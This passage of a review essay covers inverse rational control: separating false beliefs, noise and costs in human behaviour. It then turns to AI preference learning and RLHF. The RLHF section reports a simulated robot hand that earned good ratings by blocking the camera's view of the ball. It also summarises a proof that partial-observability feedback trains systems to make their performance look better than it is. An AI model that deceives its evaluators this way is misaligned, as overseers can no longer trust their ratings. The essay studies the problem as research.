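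These results make it plausible that gaze follows belief, but they compare gaze with the target's true location in subjects whose steering was nearly unbiased. A better test would use people who haven't yet received feedback, because where they believe the target is should differ from where it actually is. A person who perceives 83 percent of their speed and has just covered 4 meters toward a target at 4 meters should be looking about 0.7 meters ahead, where they believe the target is. Gaze might also help distinguish the slow-speed prior from the leak. Halfway to the target, the prior would put the believed target 0.35 meters too far ahead, while the leak from the earlier table would put it only 0.15 meters too far. Researchers could also compare gaze with the beliefs of an agent fitted only to steering, which would test inverse rational control directly.

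In *Primate Gaze Behavior Reflects Change of Mind in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, Choi, Alefantis and colleagues (2026) extended the task by showing two targets one after the other and letting the subject choose. Monkeys and people sometimes abandoned the first target for the second, which Choi and colleagues describe as a tradeoff between uncertain memory and the cost of getting there. The subjects' eye movements predicted these changes of mind. This design could help with model fitting because an experimenter can vary how long ago the first target appeared without changing its distance. The delay should affect how well the subject remembers the target but not the cost of reaching it.

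People also use gaze for other purposes, so researchers can't infer a belief from it in every task. In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* (2022), people in virtual mazes quickly looked along the path they were about to take, and divided their attention between the goal and the passages that mattered for reaching it. Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe how walkers on rough ground look at where they will be in about 1.5 seconds. Walkers also accept a longer route to avoid climbing, and how much longer depends on their leg length, so they seem to know quite well how much effort a route will take them. To model where such a walker looks, a researcher would need to know how uncertain they are about the terrain, how much a glance would reduce that uncertainty, how precisely they expect to place their feet, and how much they want to avoid effort and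 stumbling. Rothkopf and Hayhoe propose estimating such unknowns with inverse models.

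## Wrong inference or internal noise as the source of variable behavior

Bonnen's Kalman filter estimate of perceptual noise included the effects of everything the model left out. Later models leave out less, but much of what they estimate as perceptual noise can still come from other sources.

The resulting estimate of noise can be too low or too high. The dot tracker has perceptual noise of 2 and assumes steps of 2 instead of 1. A researcher who overlooks this mistake will infer noise of 1 from how quickly the cursor follows the dot, but about 2.4 from the average distance between the cursor and the dot, because the mistaken assumption adds to the person's errors. The two estimates would agree if the researcher's model were right, but a fit that returns a single number for noise can hide the conflict.

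### Two cues with the wrong weights

In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma, Pitkow and colleagues (2012) argue that much of the variability that neuroscientists attribute to noise in the brain comes from inference that is deterministic but wrong.

Suppose a person locates an object from a visual cue and a sound. Both cues contain random errors that come from the display and the loudspeaker, with standard deviations of 1 for the visual cue and 2 for the sound. If the person gives the visual cue a weight of w and the sound a weight of 1 − w, the variance of their responses is

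w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4

The best weight is 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.8. A person who weights the cues equally has a variance of 1.25. A researcher who assumes optimal weighting will attribute the extra 0.45 to internal noise, even though this person has none.

Beck and colleagues give the example of a politician who averages two weekly polls, one of 900 people and one of 100. If true approval stays at 60 percent, the average fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the best weighting. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* calls this kind of variability "variance", meaning oversensitivity to particular observations, and uses "noise" only for intrinsic randomness.

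Equal weighting is rational for someone who believes the cues are equally reliable. Fitting a model that allows people to be wrong about reliability could therefore reveal the mistake, as it can for colored cues in Wu and colleagues' foraging model. Many of the tracking and navigation models can't reveal it, because they assume that people know how noisy their observations are.

Beck and colleagues give two reasons to expect wrong inference to matter more than noise in neurons. First, exact inference is often impossible. In smell, for example, the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of odors that might be present, so the brain has to approximate. Second, independent noise averages out over many neurons. If each neuron's estimate has independent noise with a variance of 45, averaging over 100 neurons reduces the variance to 0.45, which is as much as the wrong weights add in the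 example with two cues. With 10,000 neurons it falls to 0.0045, but the wrong weights still add 0.45. Beck and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated network that combined sight and hearing. More neurons brought its errors close to the theoretical minimum only if the connections gave the cues the right weights.

The averaging argument doesn't apply to noise that many neurons share, such as changes in attention. But if Beck and colleagues are right, the problem extends to fitted motor noise. They suggest that limbs are too complex for the brain to model perfectly, so much of the variability in movement should arise in planning rather than in the muscles.

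### Showing the same noise twice

An experimenter can test for wrong inference by presenting exactly the same stimulus twice, including its random errors, and checking whether the person responds the same way. Vision researchers call this a double-pass experiment. The table shows what would happen with three people with the same overall variability. The object is always straight ahead, and each person either points to it or says whether it is to the left or right.

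| | Variance of pointing | Correlation between repeats | Same left-right answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, internal noise with a variance of 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Equal weights, no internal noise | 1.25 | 1 | 100% |
| Equal weights, cue errors arise inside the senses | 1.25 | 0 | 50% |

The test clearly separates the first two people. The third has the same wrong weights as the second, but never repeats an error because the errors in the cues are new each time. Someone using the test would attribute all of this person's variability to internal noise, although better weights would remove 36 percent of the variability.

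Beck and colleagues give an extreme example of this. A simulated detector has to tell whether a striped patch is tilted 5 degrees left or right, with a little noise added to every pixel to represent noise in the eye. A detector designed for stripes half as wide gave responses with a standard deviation 54 times that of the best detector. Without the pixel noise, neither detector's responses would have varied. A detector for the wrong stripes hardly responds to the patch, so real mistakes are probably much milder. Still, the variability that repeats when the same stimulus is shown again is only a lower limit on what wrong inference contributes.

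Another proposed test doesn't require repeating the same stimulus. Random dots and striped patches can carry equal information about speed, but the brain's motion detectors probably handle stripes better. If the noise in Bayesian models of speed perception is internal, it should be the same for both patterns, but if it partly reflects wrong inference, it should be larger for the dots.

A double-pass version of Bonnen's tracking task would be fairly easy to run. The blob moved on a background of flickering pixels, which the fitted models ignore. If a chance cluster of bright pixels leads someone to move the cursor left, the fit can only attribute this to perceptual or motor noise. Replaying the same video would show how much of this noise repeats. Navigation is harder to test this way, because small differences in steering soon change what the person sees.

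### Errors in adding up the evidence

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) used repeated stimuli to split the variability in people's choices into its sources. Participants saw 2 to 16 "cards", each a striped pattern with a different tilt, at about three per second, and then said which of two decks the cards came from. The decks were centered on tilts of 45 degrees to either side of vertical but overlapped heavily. A card tilted θ degrees toward one deck's side raises the log odds of that deck by sin 2θ, and the best strategy is to add up these values.

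Errors in seeing the cards, or in interpreting and adding up the evidence, accumulate as the sequence gets longer, while randomness in the final choice doesn't depend on how many cards there are. In the experiment, variability rose almost linearly with the number of cards, so randomness in the final choice couldn't be the main source.

To measure eyesight separately, Drugowitsch and colleagues sometimes played a tone with the last card as a signal to judge only that card. The smallest tilt participants could reliably detect was about 2.4 degrees. Misperceiving a card by that much changes the log odds by at most 0.08, while a card at the center of a deck changes them by 1. Fitting the full sequences with sensory noise alone required a threshold of 21 degrees. Without the separate measurement, a researcher could have concluded that participants' eyesight was almost nine times worse than it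 was.

In a model with all three sources, inference accounted for 89 percent of the variability in one experiment and 96 percent in another. In a further experiment, 18 people saw every sequence again later without knowing it. Consistent errors accounted for 33 percent of the variability with two decks and 37 percent with three. People gave too much weight to the latest cards and to cards that were nearly horizontal or vertical. The remaining variability, about two thirds, was mostly random error in the inference itself.

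These results support Beck and colleagues' view that most variability doesn't come from the eyes or hands, but contradict the idea that it is mostly deterministic. Wrong inference might still have amplified small visual errors, but it would have had to magnify them almost ninefold, which seems like a lot in such a simple task. People might also have been responding consistently to something the experimenters didn't repeat, such as the previous trial. They did lean toward the deck that had just been correct, but Drugowitsch and colleagues accounted for this and found no sign of slowly drifting biases.

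*Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, by Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, later found a similar gap between people and optimal inference. Participants in a sequential categorization task were right 77 percent of the time, while optimal inference with the same visual errors would have been right 87 percent of the time. A recent review, *Noise in Cognition*, treats computational noise as a separate category from sensory and response noise, but most of the inverse methods for tracking and navigation have no parameter for it.

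### When people are not rational even by their own lights

Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, tested whether people choose what is best under their own beliefs, as inverse rational control assumes. Twenty-four people saw a row of 100 dots and imagined them as children in a courtyard, one of whom had thrown a ball at the opposite wall. The ball landed roughly opposite the thrower, but less precisely after a long throw. Participants had to circle the thrower. The row of dots was the prior, so participants didn't have to learn or remember it.

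Acerbi and colleagues compared 24 models of the participants, all of which could be wrong about how precise the throws were. A model that always chose the best target under its own belief, the subjectively optimal choice, fitted much worse than one with random variation in the decision. In the better model, the probability of choosing a target is proportional to

(belief in that target)^κ

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the thrower is in one group of children and a 30 percent chance that the thrower is in another, equally spread-out group. With κ = 1, they pick the first group 70 percent of the time. With κ = 3, they pick it 93 percent of the time, and with a very large κ, almost always. Most participants' choices were more consistent than κ = 1 implies but still noticeably random.

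The best model also included noisy estimates of the prior, occasional lapses, and wrong beliefs about the precision of the throws. Adding noise in seeing where the ball landed didn't improve it. So people were both mistaken and inconsistent, and a model that included only one of these would have had to overestimate it to account for the other. But κ doesn't distinguish noise in the belief from randomness in the choice, and without repeated trials it could also include consistent errors that the models left out.

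Random errors of inference cause a further problem if people don't know about them. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of an array of striped patches. They found that people allowed for noise in their senses but not for noise from combining the patches.

If people don't know about some of their own noise, a researcher can infer the wrong prior from their behavior. For example, a person might have a Gaussian prior with a width of 1, sensory noise of 1, and further noise of 1 from combining the evidence. If they don't know about the further noise, they use a gain of 0.5 instead of the best value, 0.33. A researcher who measures the total noise and assumes the person knows about all of it will infer a prior width of 1.41, which is 41 percent too large.

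### Fitting a false belief and noise together

Weiss, Chambon and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, estimated a possibly mistaken belief and computational noise in the same fit. Twenty-four people saw sequences of tilted bars from one of two categories. In one condition they reported which category the bars came from, and in the other they chose which of two keys would produce bars from a target category. The correct answer reversed on 12.5 percent of trials on average. The bars were equally informative in both conditions.

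The fit estimated each person's assumed reversal rate and inference noise. The noise was about the same in both conditions, but the average assumed rate was 19.1 percent when people only watched and 11.5 percent when they chose the key. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the current state after one trial should start the next trial 75 percent sure with the higher rate and 81 percent sure with the lower one. People therefore needed more contrary evidence to change their answer when their own actions produced the bars.

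If these beliefs are real, people should do better with the keys when reversals are rare and better at watching when reversals are frequent. The experimenters had secretly varied the reversal rate between 8.3 and 16.7 percent, and accuracy differed as predicted. A general increase in noise in one condition wouldn't produce this crossover. But both kinds of blocks came from the same experiment, so testing the fitted beliefs in a new experiment would give stronger evidence.

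A belief in frequent reversals makes people discount old evidence, but so could a cost of holding precise beliefs. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* shows that with a precision cost of λ, the best affordable belief is proportional to

(prior × sensory likelihood)^(1/(1 + λ))

Each new observation multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by the same factor, which is 0.8 when λ = 0.25. If someone estimates how often a fair coin lands heads by averaging past flips with these weights, the estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, even without internal noise. A researcher who knows the sequence of flips can predict these fluctuations, but one who looks only at the spread of the estimates will mistake them for internal noise. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show whether the person believes the coin's bias keeps changing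 or finds precision costly.

According to *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (2021), a cost on precision leads people to overestimate small probabilities on average, with a bias that fluctuates, whereas a cost on unpredictability leads people to underestimate them, with a constant bias.

### Can any behavior count as optimal?

Obermayer and Muckler pointed out that any control system is optimal for something, and some researchers accept a version of this on principle. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues argue in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (2015) that poor or even pathological behavior isn't evidence against optimal inference, because inference is optimal relative to the agent's own model. Inverse rational control starts from the same idea.

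In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) reviewed eight kinds of perceptual tasks and found deviations from the standard optimal models in all of them. They also reanalyzed data from 17 people who judged whether a pattern was tilted left or right. In 57 of 68 sessions, the person significantly favored one answer, and these preferences were fairly stable. A group can therefore look unbiased on average even if most of its members are biased.

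Researchers can usually explain a deviation from optimal behavior by adding a new assumption. For instance, people may rarely report faint signals because false alarms feel like lying to them. Rahnev and Denison object that researchers properly test few of these explanations, which leaves many of them "just-so stories". They consider it meaningless to claim in general that people are or aren't optimal, and want researchers to build detailed models of observers and test each assumption in further experiments.

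In a reply, *Credo for optimality*, Stocker (2019) agrees that the distinction between optimal and suboptimal isn't useful for comparing models, but points out that the focus on optimality helped researchers derive these models. Stocker would keep the assumption of optimality and add constraints on what the brain can process. In another commentary, Bachmann doubts that a general model can succeed, because people differ so much. This is less of a problem for inverse rational control, which usually fits each person separately.

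In practice, the two sides are fairly similar. Inverse rational control can use rationality as a rule for turning assumed beliefs and costs into predictions, without claiming that people are rational in general. Recent perceptual modeling also does this. *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance* uses "imperfectly optimal observers" that account for their own sensory uncertainty but can have wrong or incomplete beliefs.

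### Predictions that could fail

A restricted family of models can be wrong even if it allows mistaken beliefs. Suppose that an experimenter uses a clear and a blurred version of the visual cue, and a clear and a muffled version of the sound. For a rational person without a strong prior, the ratio of the two weights depends only on how noisy they think each cue is. These are one person's weights on the visual cue:

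| | Clear sound | Muffled sound |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 50% | 80% |
| Blurred image | 33% | ? |

With the clear image, muffling the sound changes the ratio of image weight to sound weight from 1:1 to 4:1. Muffling must also multiply the ratio by four with the blurred image, from 1:2 to 2:1, so the blurred image should get 67 percent of the weight when the sound is muffled. If the person gives it 50 percent instead, no fixed set of beliefs about the four cues can make their behavior rational. The researcher could still fit the data by letting these beliefs change with every pairing, but then the model would no longer predict anything.

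Someone who always averages the two cues would pass this test, and the fit would imply that they consider all four cues equally reliable, but they may just be averaging out of habit. The researcher could ask them to bet on a location using only the clear image or only the blurred one. If they think the two images are equally reliable, they shouldn't prefer either.

Researchers should also fit simple rules that don't assume rationality. In *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*, people judged whether parts of a contour lined up, and a simple linear rule explained their answers better than the Bayesian model did. Their answers were also less accurate than those of a Bayesian observer with the same noise. The study estimated the noise from both this task and a separate task about height, so the estimate didn't rest entirely on the model under test.

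Comparing a flawless Bayesian model with a simple rule can be misleading because people may use the right strategy imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* makes this point and recommends fitting both strategies with and without computational errors, which gives four models instead of two. If the imprecise Bayesian model fits best, people probably combine evidence in roughly the right way, but with computational errors.

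Measuring perceptual noise in a separate task limits how much variability researchers can attribute to it, as the 2.4-degree threshold did in the card experiment. In a tracking or navigation study, a researcher could fix perceptual noise at the measured value and see whether the model still fits. If it doesn't, the remaining errors must come from somewhere else, such as a wrong belief, computational noise or an unsteady hand. But the separate task has to closely resemble the main one, because people may see less well while tracking, as Ambrosi and colleagues' experiment suggested.

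## Use in learning human preferences for AI systems

A driver who avoids a bridge may dislike it, or may wrongly think that traffic there is usually bad. We can predict the driver's route without knowing which is true, but a system that plans routes for the driver needs to know, because it should respect a dislike but not a mistake. Developers who train AI systems to infer people's preferences from their behavior often assume that people know how the world works, so their systems will mistake false beliefs for preferences.

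*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a model of drivers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, as probably the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The survey interprets the fitted quantities as trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. But if many drivers avoid a road because they wrongly think it is slow, a method that assumes they know the travel times will infer that they dislike the road, however many trips it uses.

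### A bridge that seems slower than it is

Suppose the route over the bridge takes 20 minutes when traffic is clear and 40 minutes when there is a jam, while the ring road always takes 30. Jams occur on 20 percent of days, so the bridge takes 24 minutes on average. The driver thinks they occur on 60 percent of days, which would make the average 32. The driver cares only about travel time but chooses a little randomly, like Wu and colleagues' simulated foragers, with a temperature of 2 minutes. The ring road seems 2 minutes faster, so the driver takes it on 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent, of days.

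A developer who assumes that the driver knows the true jam rate would expect someone who only wants to save time to take the bridge on 95 percent of days. To explain why this driver takes it on only 27 percent, the developer has to add a dislike of the bridge worth 8 minutes. A developer who fits the driver's belief first finds no dislike, and can then look for the best route under the true jam rate:

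| | Assumes the driver knows the jam rate | Fits the driver's belief first |
|---|---|---|
| Jam rate the driver is taken to believe | 20% | 60% |
| Inferred dislike of the bridge | 8 minutes | 0 |
| Average cost of the bridge under the true jam rate | 24 + 8 = 32 | 24 |
| Cost of the ring road | 30 | 30 |
| Recommended route | Ring road | Bridge |

The first developer's system adds 6 minutes per trip to the driver's travel time. It will also make mistakes elsewhere, such as recommending a 30-minute detour in a city where the bridge never jams and takes 25 minutes.

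Fitting the driver's belief first is difficult because the choices determine only the sum 20p + d, which is 12 here. In this sum, p is the jam rate the driver believes in and d is the dislike of the bridge in minutes. A belief in frequent jams and a dislike of the bridge can therefore explain the same choices, just as a mistaken belief and an effort cost could in the tracking examples. To separate them, the developer needs a situation in which they predict different choices. For example, a display could show the driver that the bridge is clear today. The driver would then take the bridge 99 percent of the time with no dislike of it, but only 73 percent of the time with a dislike of 8 minutes. The probability of ten crossings in a row would be 94 percent without the dislike and 4 percent with it.

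A system can also attribute too much to false beliefs. If the driver knows the jam rate and actually dislikes the bridge, a system that recommends it anyway makes each trip worse by the equivalent of 2 minutes. That is less than the 6 minutes lost in the opposite case, but people may reasonably resent a system that treats their tastes as errors.

### Learning beliefs and rewards together

Machine learning researchers were working on this problem before the first papers on inverse rational control. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, distinguished three unknowns: the agent's reward function, what the agent believes about the dynamics, and the true dynamics. They choose the parameters that maximize

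Σₜ [log π(aₜ | sₜ) + log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The policy π depends on the reward and the agent's beliefs, while P contains only the true dynamics.

In their experiments, Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent's beliefs were correct. A simulated traveler crossed a landscape taken from a satellite image, where a step succeeded 80 percent of the time on open ground and 30 percent of the time in the forest. If the traveler knows this, a detour around the forest is evidence that the forest is hard to cross, even if nobody recorded a step there. With few demonstrations, the method therefore estimated both the rewards and the dynamics better than methods that learned the dynamics only from recorded steps. This relies on the traveler being right, and Herman and colleagues left the difference between the true dynamics and the agent's beliefs for later work.

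In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied people whose beliefs are wrong. They first learn a person's subjective model from tasks where the goal is known, then use that model to infer what the person wants in new tasks. In the bridge example, they would ask the driver to reach the station as fast as possible. Any dislike of the bridge would then not matter, so the driver's choices would reveal the jam rate the driver believes in.

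The method models human choices with maximum causal entropy, except that the value of an action depends on what the person expects to happen next, which may differ from what actually happens. Each training task has its own known reward, but the person's believed dynamics are the same in all of them. The model is fitted by finding the believed dynamics that make the recorded actions most probable.

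One training task isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because assuming they believe every action leads straight to the target could explain almost anything they do on the way there. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same action can't lead straight to all of them. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

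One experiment tested reward learning on simulated people who had mixed up the controls for moving around a grid of 49 squares. For example, pressing "left" might move them down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from their behavior, but it recovered accurate ones when it used the beliefs about the controls that the new method had learned. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which had to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

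Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. From the fit, the researchers found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. They used the fit to build an assistant that, whenever a player pressed a key, inferred where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would take it there. With the assistant, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (both p < 0.0001). On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

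This shows that the fitted model was useful, but not that it describes a belief. People who can't react quickly enough may also play as if the game were slower, even if they know its speed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 percent, and the study didn't compare it with a simpler assistant that just slowed everything down, which might have helped too. The study also tested only assistance, so the evidence that the method improves reward learning comes entirely from simulated people.

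Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to estimating rewards and beliefs together, in larger tasks. They point out that inverse rational control and similar methods had been limited to simple, highly constrained settings. Their fit maximizes the average of

log π(a | s; θ) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

where P̂ is the person's subjective model and s′ is the state that really came next. The weight λ expresses how accurate the researcher expects the person's model to be. Without the second term, the fit can explain an action equally well by a high reward or by an unrealistic hope about where the action leads.

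In a small grid where only one corner had any value, the method assigned that corner 21 percent of the total estimated value with a very low λ and 43 percent with a λ of 0.5. On standard simulated robots, the two versions of the method beat earlier methods in six of nine settings. But the experts in all these tests were artificial agents, and Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

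Their prior wouldn't help in the bridge example. All combinations with 20p + d = 12 explain the driver's choices equally well, so the second term determines the estimate. Since that term favors accurate beliefs, the best estimate is a believed jam rate of 20 percent and a dislike of 8 minutes, however small λ is. This is the mistake we wanted to avoid. The prior resolves the ambiguity correctly only if the person is in fact well informed.

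### Why no amount of behavior is enough

The display could separate a false belief from a dislike because we assumed that the driver usually picks the route that seems better. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R).

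Every reward function is compatible with every behavior, because for any behavior there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. This goes further than Obermayer and Muckler's point about loss functions, because the planner is also unconstrained, so the reward doesn't even have to make the behavior look sensible. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

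Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. For the driver, these explanations all fit perfectly:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| Short trips | Usually takes the route that seems faster |
| Long trips | Usually takes the route that seems worse for this goal |
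| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that happens to give these choices |
| To do whatever they in fact do | Does it |

The explanation in the second row reverses both the goal and the way of choosing, so the two changes cancel. It needs hardly any extra code, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The explanations in the last two rows are probably even simpler than the one in the first. Any program that gives a planner and a reward also determines the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself. The last two explanations add almost nothing to that description, while a reasonable explanation has to add a good deal, such as how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last step informally and label it a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people disagree about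 what is rational and change their own minds about it. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be derived from observations. They don't consider the situation hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

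### The assumptions that a laboratory task provides

Inverse rational control avoids this problem by assuming a nearly rational planner and a short list of possible rewards. In a tracking task, the cost has to increase with the distance between cursor and target, which rules out the possibility that the person wants to miss. This assumption is hard to dispute when the experimenter has just asked the person to follow the target. The experimenter can also change what the person sees to distinguish between explanations.

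When inferring preferences from everyday choices, a developer can safely rule out implausible explanations, such as a driver wanting long trips. It is harder to choose among explanations that are all plausible. Suppose someone stays up late watching videos and regrets it in the morning. They may value the videos more than the sleep, underestimate how tired they will be, or know what they would prefer and fail to do it. Inverse rational control can represent the first possibility as a reward and the second as a belief, but it cannot represent the third, so it would have to explain a failure of self-control as a reward or a belief.

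We also can't assume that people are rational given their beliefs, as Acerbi and colleagues' experiment showed. In everyday life, nobody has set the goal, so many more rewards are possible. The sensorimotor experiments therefore show that we can infer beliefs and costs together under the right assumptions, but not which assumptions are right for everyday decisions such as choosing a job or a bedtime.

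### Small errors in the model of the person

Developers will never have a perfect model of human behavior, so it matters how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one alarming and one reassuring result about this sensitivity in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Hong and colleagues show that in tasks with continuous actions, for any model and any dataset, there is a hypothetical person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. Real people don't behave like this, since someone who often pushes a joystick to 0.500 will also often push it to 0.501.

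The reassuring result requires that the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) × D

where c measures the curvature and D is the average divergence between the person's real choices and the model's. If the person has false beliefs about the dynamics, D is in turn at most proportional to the size of the error in those beliefs. The constant can be huge, however. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a belief that is wrong by one percentage point gives a limit of 16 for D. A model could stay within that limit and still make a person's typical action almost nine million times too improbable. The theorem tells developers that better models will help, but not that their current model is good enough.

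Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. In simulated grids and the spacecraft game, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward, including when simulated people had false beliefs about the dynamics. They also recorded 10 people playing the spacecraft game, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers mixed more of this real behavior into an optimal model, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. But this mixing guarantees that the model approaches the truth, whereas a real improvement may fix one error and leave another. The experiment also had only one number to infer, the pad's position.

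Other theoretical results are less encouraging. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a model of perfectly optimal people is not robust to any misspecification, while a model in which people choose better actions more often is robust to many kinds. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that the second model is robust to any error in the assumed temperature, but proves that a wide class of models is not robust to even a slightly wrong discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about wrong dynamics, the case that matters for false beliefs.

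The bridge example helps reconcile these results. If the only unknown is a general dislike of the bridge, each percentage point of error in the assumed jam rate changes the estimate by 0.2 minutes, so small errors do little harm. But the reward could also depend on whether the bridge is clear. A strange driver might dislike crossing a clear bridge as much as 12 extra minutes and enjoy a jam as much as 8 saved ones. If this driver believes that jams occur on 60 percent of days, the two feelings cancel on average (0.4 × 12 = 0.6 × 8), and the driver makes the same choices as the original driver. Under the true jam rate, the feelings no longer cancel, and crossing the bridge is as bad for this driver as a trip of 24 + 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 8 = 32 minutes, so the ring road really is better.

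Making both feelings ten times stronger would not change the choices. With a reward this flexible, a small error about the jam rate can have an arbitrarily large effect. Even a developer who knows the driver's belief exactly can't work out the best route from these choices. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data determine the reward parameters uniquely, and sensorimotor researchers by using costs with few parameters. Someone who fits a reward with millions of parameters is much less protected from it.

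Hong and colleagues cite *Human irrationality* (2021) for the finding that a person's behavior can reveal more about their reward when they have a bias the developer knows about than when they act optimally.

### Feedback from people who don't see everything

Developers also train AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. These judgments can rest on false beliefs. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators who watched on video sometimes gave the hand good ratings when it was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked as if it were holding the ball.

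In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed feedback from people who see only part of what happened. They proved that, under certain conditions, training on this feedback always produces a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes too far to make a good impression, or both. If developers know what the evaluators could see and account for it, the feedback is sometimes enough to determine what the evaluators value, apart from a constant. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback developers collect.

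Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit each rating to what the evaluator believes the system did. If the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, the good rating is evidence that holding the ball is good. In their model, people think in terms of features, and a rating is

Σ (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (how much they value it)

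Suppose evaluators always see the hand from the front, and so always believe that it is both near the ball and holding it. From a rating of 10, the developer can infer only that the two features together are worth 10. Being near the ball might be worth all 10. If the evaluators then see a gap between the hand and the ball in a video from the side, and rate that video 1, holding the ball must be worth 9. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs across all the videos vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

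This is the same approach as in inverse rational control, with a rating in place of a movement. It requires a model of what the evaluators believe, and nobody has a list of the features people use. Lang and Forré show that instead of an exact model, a more flexible one is enough if it can represent everything the true one could and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. So far this is a theoretical proposal without experiments.

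Evaluators can also be wrong about the system's abilities. A fast route along a cliff is a good choice only for a skilled driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people's beliefs about a system's abilities affect their feedback. They showed some participants a video of a self-driving car that drove well and others a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed. All participants then compared pairs of clips, with one faster and one more cautious drive in each pair.

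The final analysis included 138 people in three groups. One group had watched a video of a crash, one had watched a video of good driving, and one had watched no video. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. A random person from the crash group would have more cautious preferences than a random person from the good-driving group about 65 percent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Still, a developer who treated these answers as pure preferences would conclude that the crash group values safety more than the good-driving group, even though the two groups differed mainly in which video they had watched.

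Dandekar and colleagues also simulated evaluators who were right or wrong about how often an agent makes random moves. When half of the agent's moves were random, training with evaluators who knew this gave an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for evaluators who thought none were. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. When 10 percent of moves were random, however, evaluators who wrongly thought none were did better, with a score of 3.1 against 1.5. Correcting people's beliefs about an AI system will therefore often improve its training, but not always. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators the system's current behavior during training. They add that the examples must be representative, since a misleading selection would manipulate people's preferences.

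### From tracking a dot to everyday choices

The most useful technique for preference learning in the sensorimotor work is inferring an agent's unrecorded beliefs. A developer can then explain a detour as an attempt to see better, as in the simulated walk toward the light, instead of assuming that the agent prefers the detour itself.

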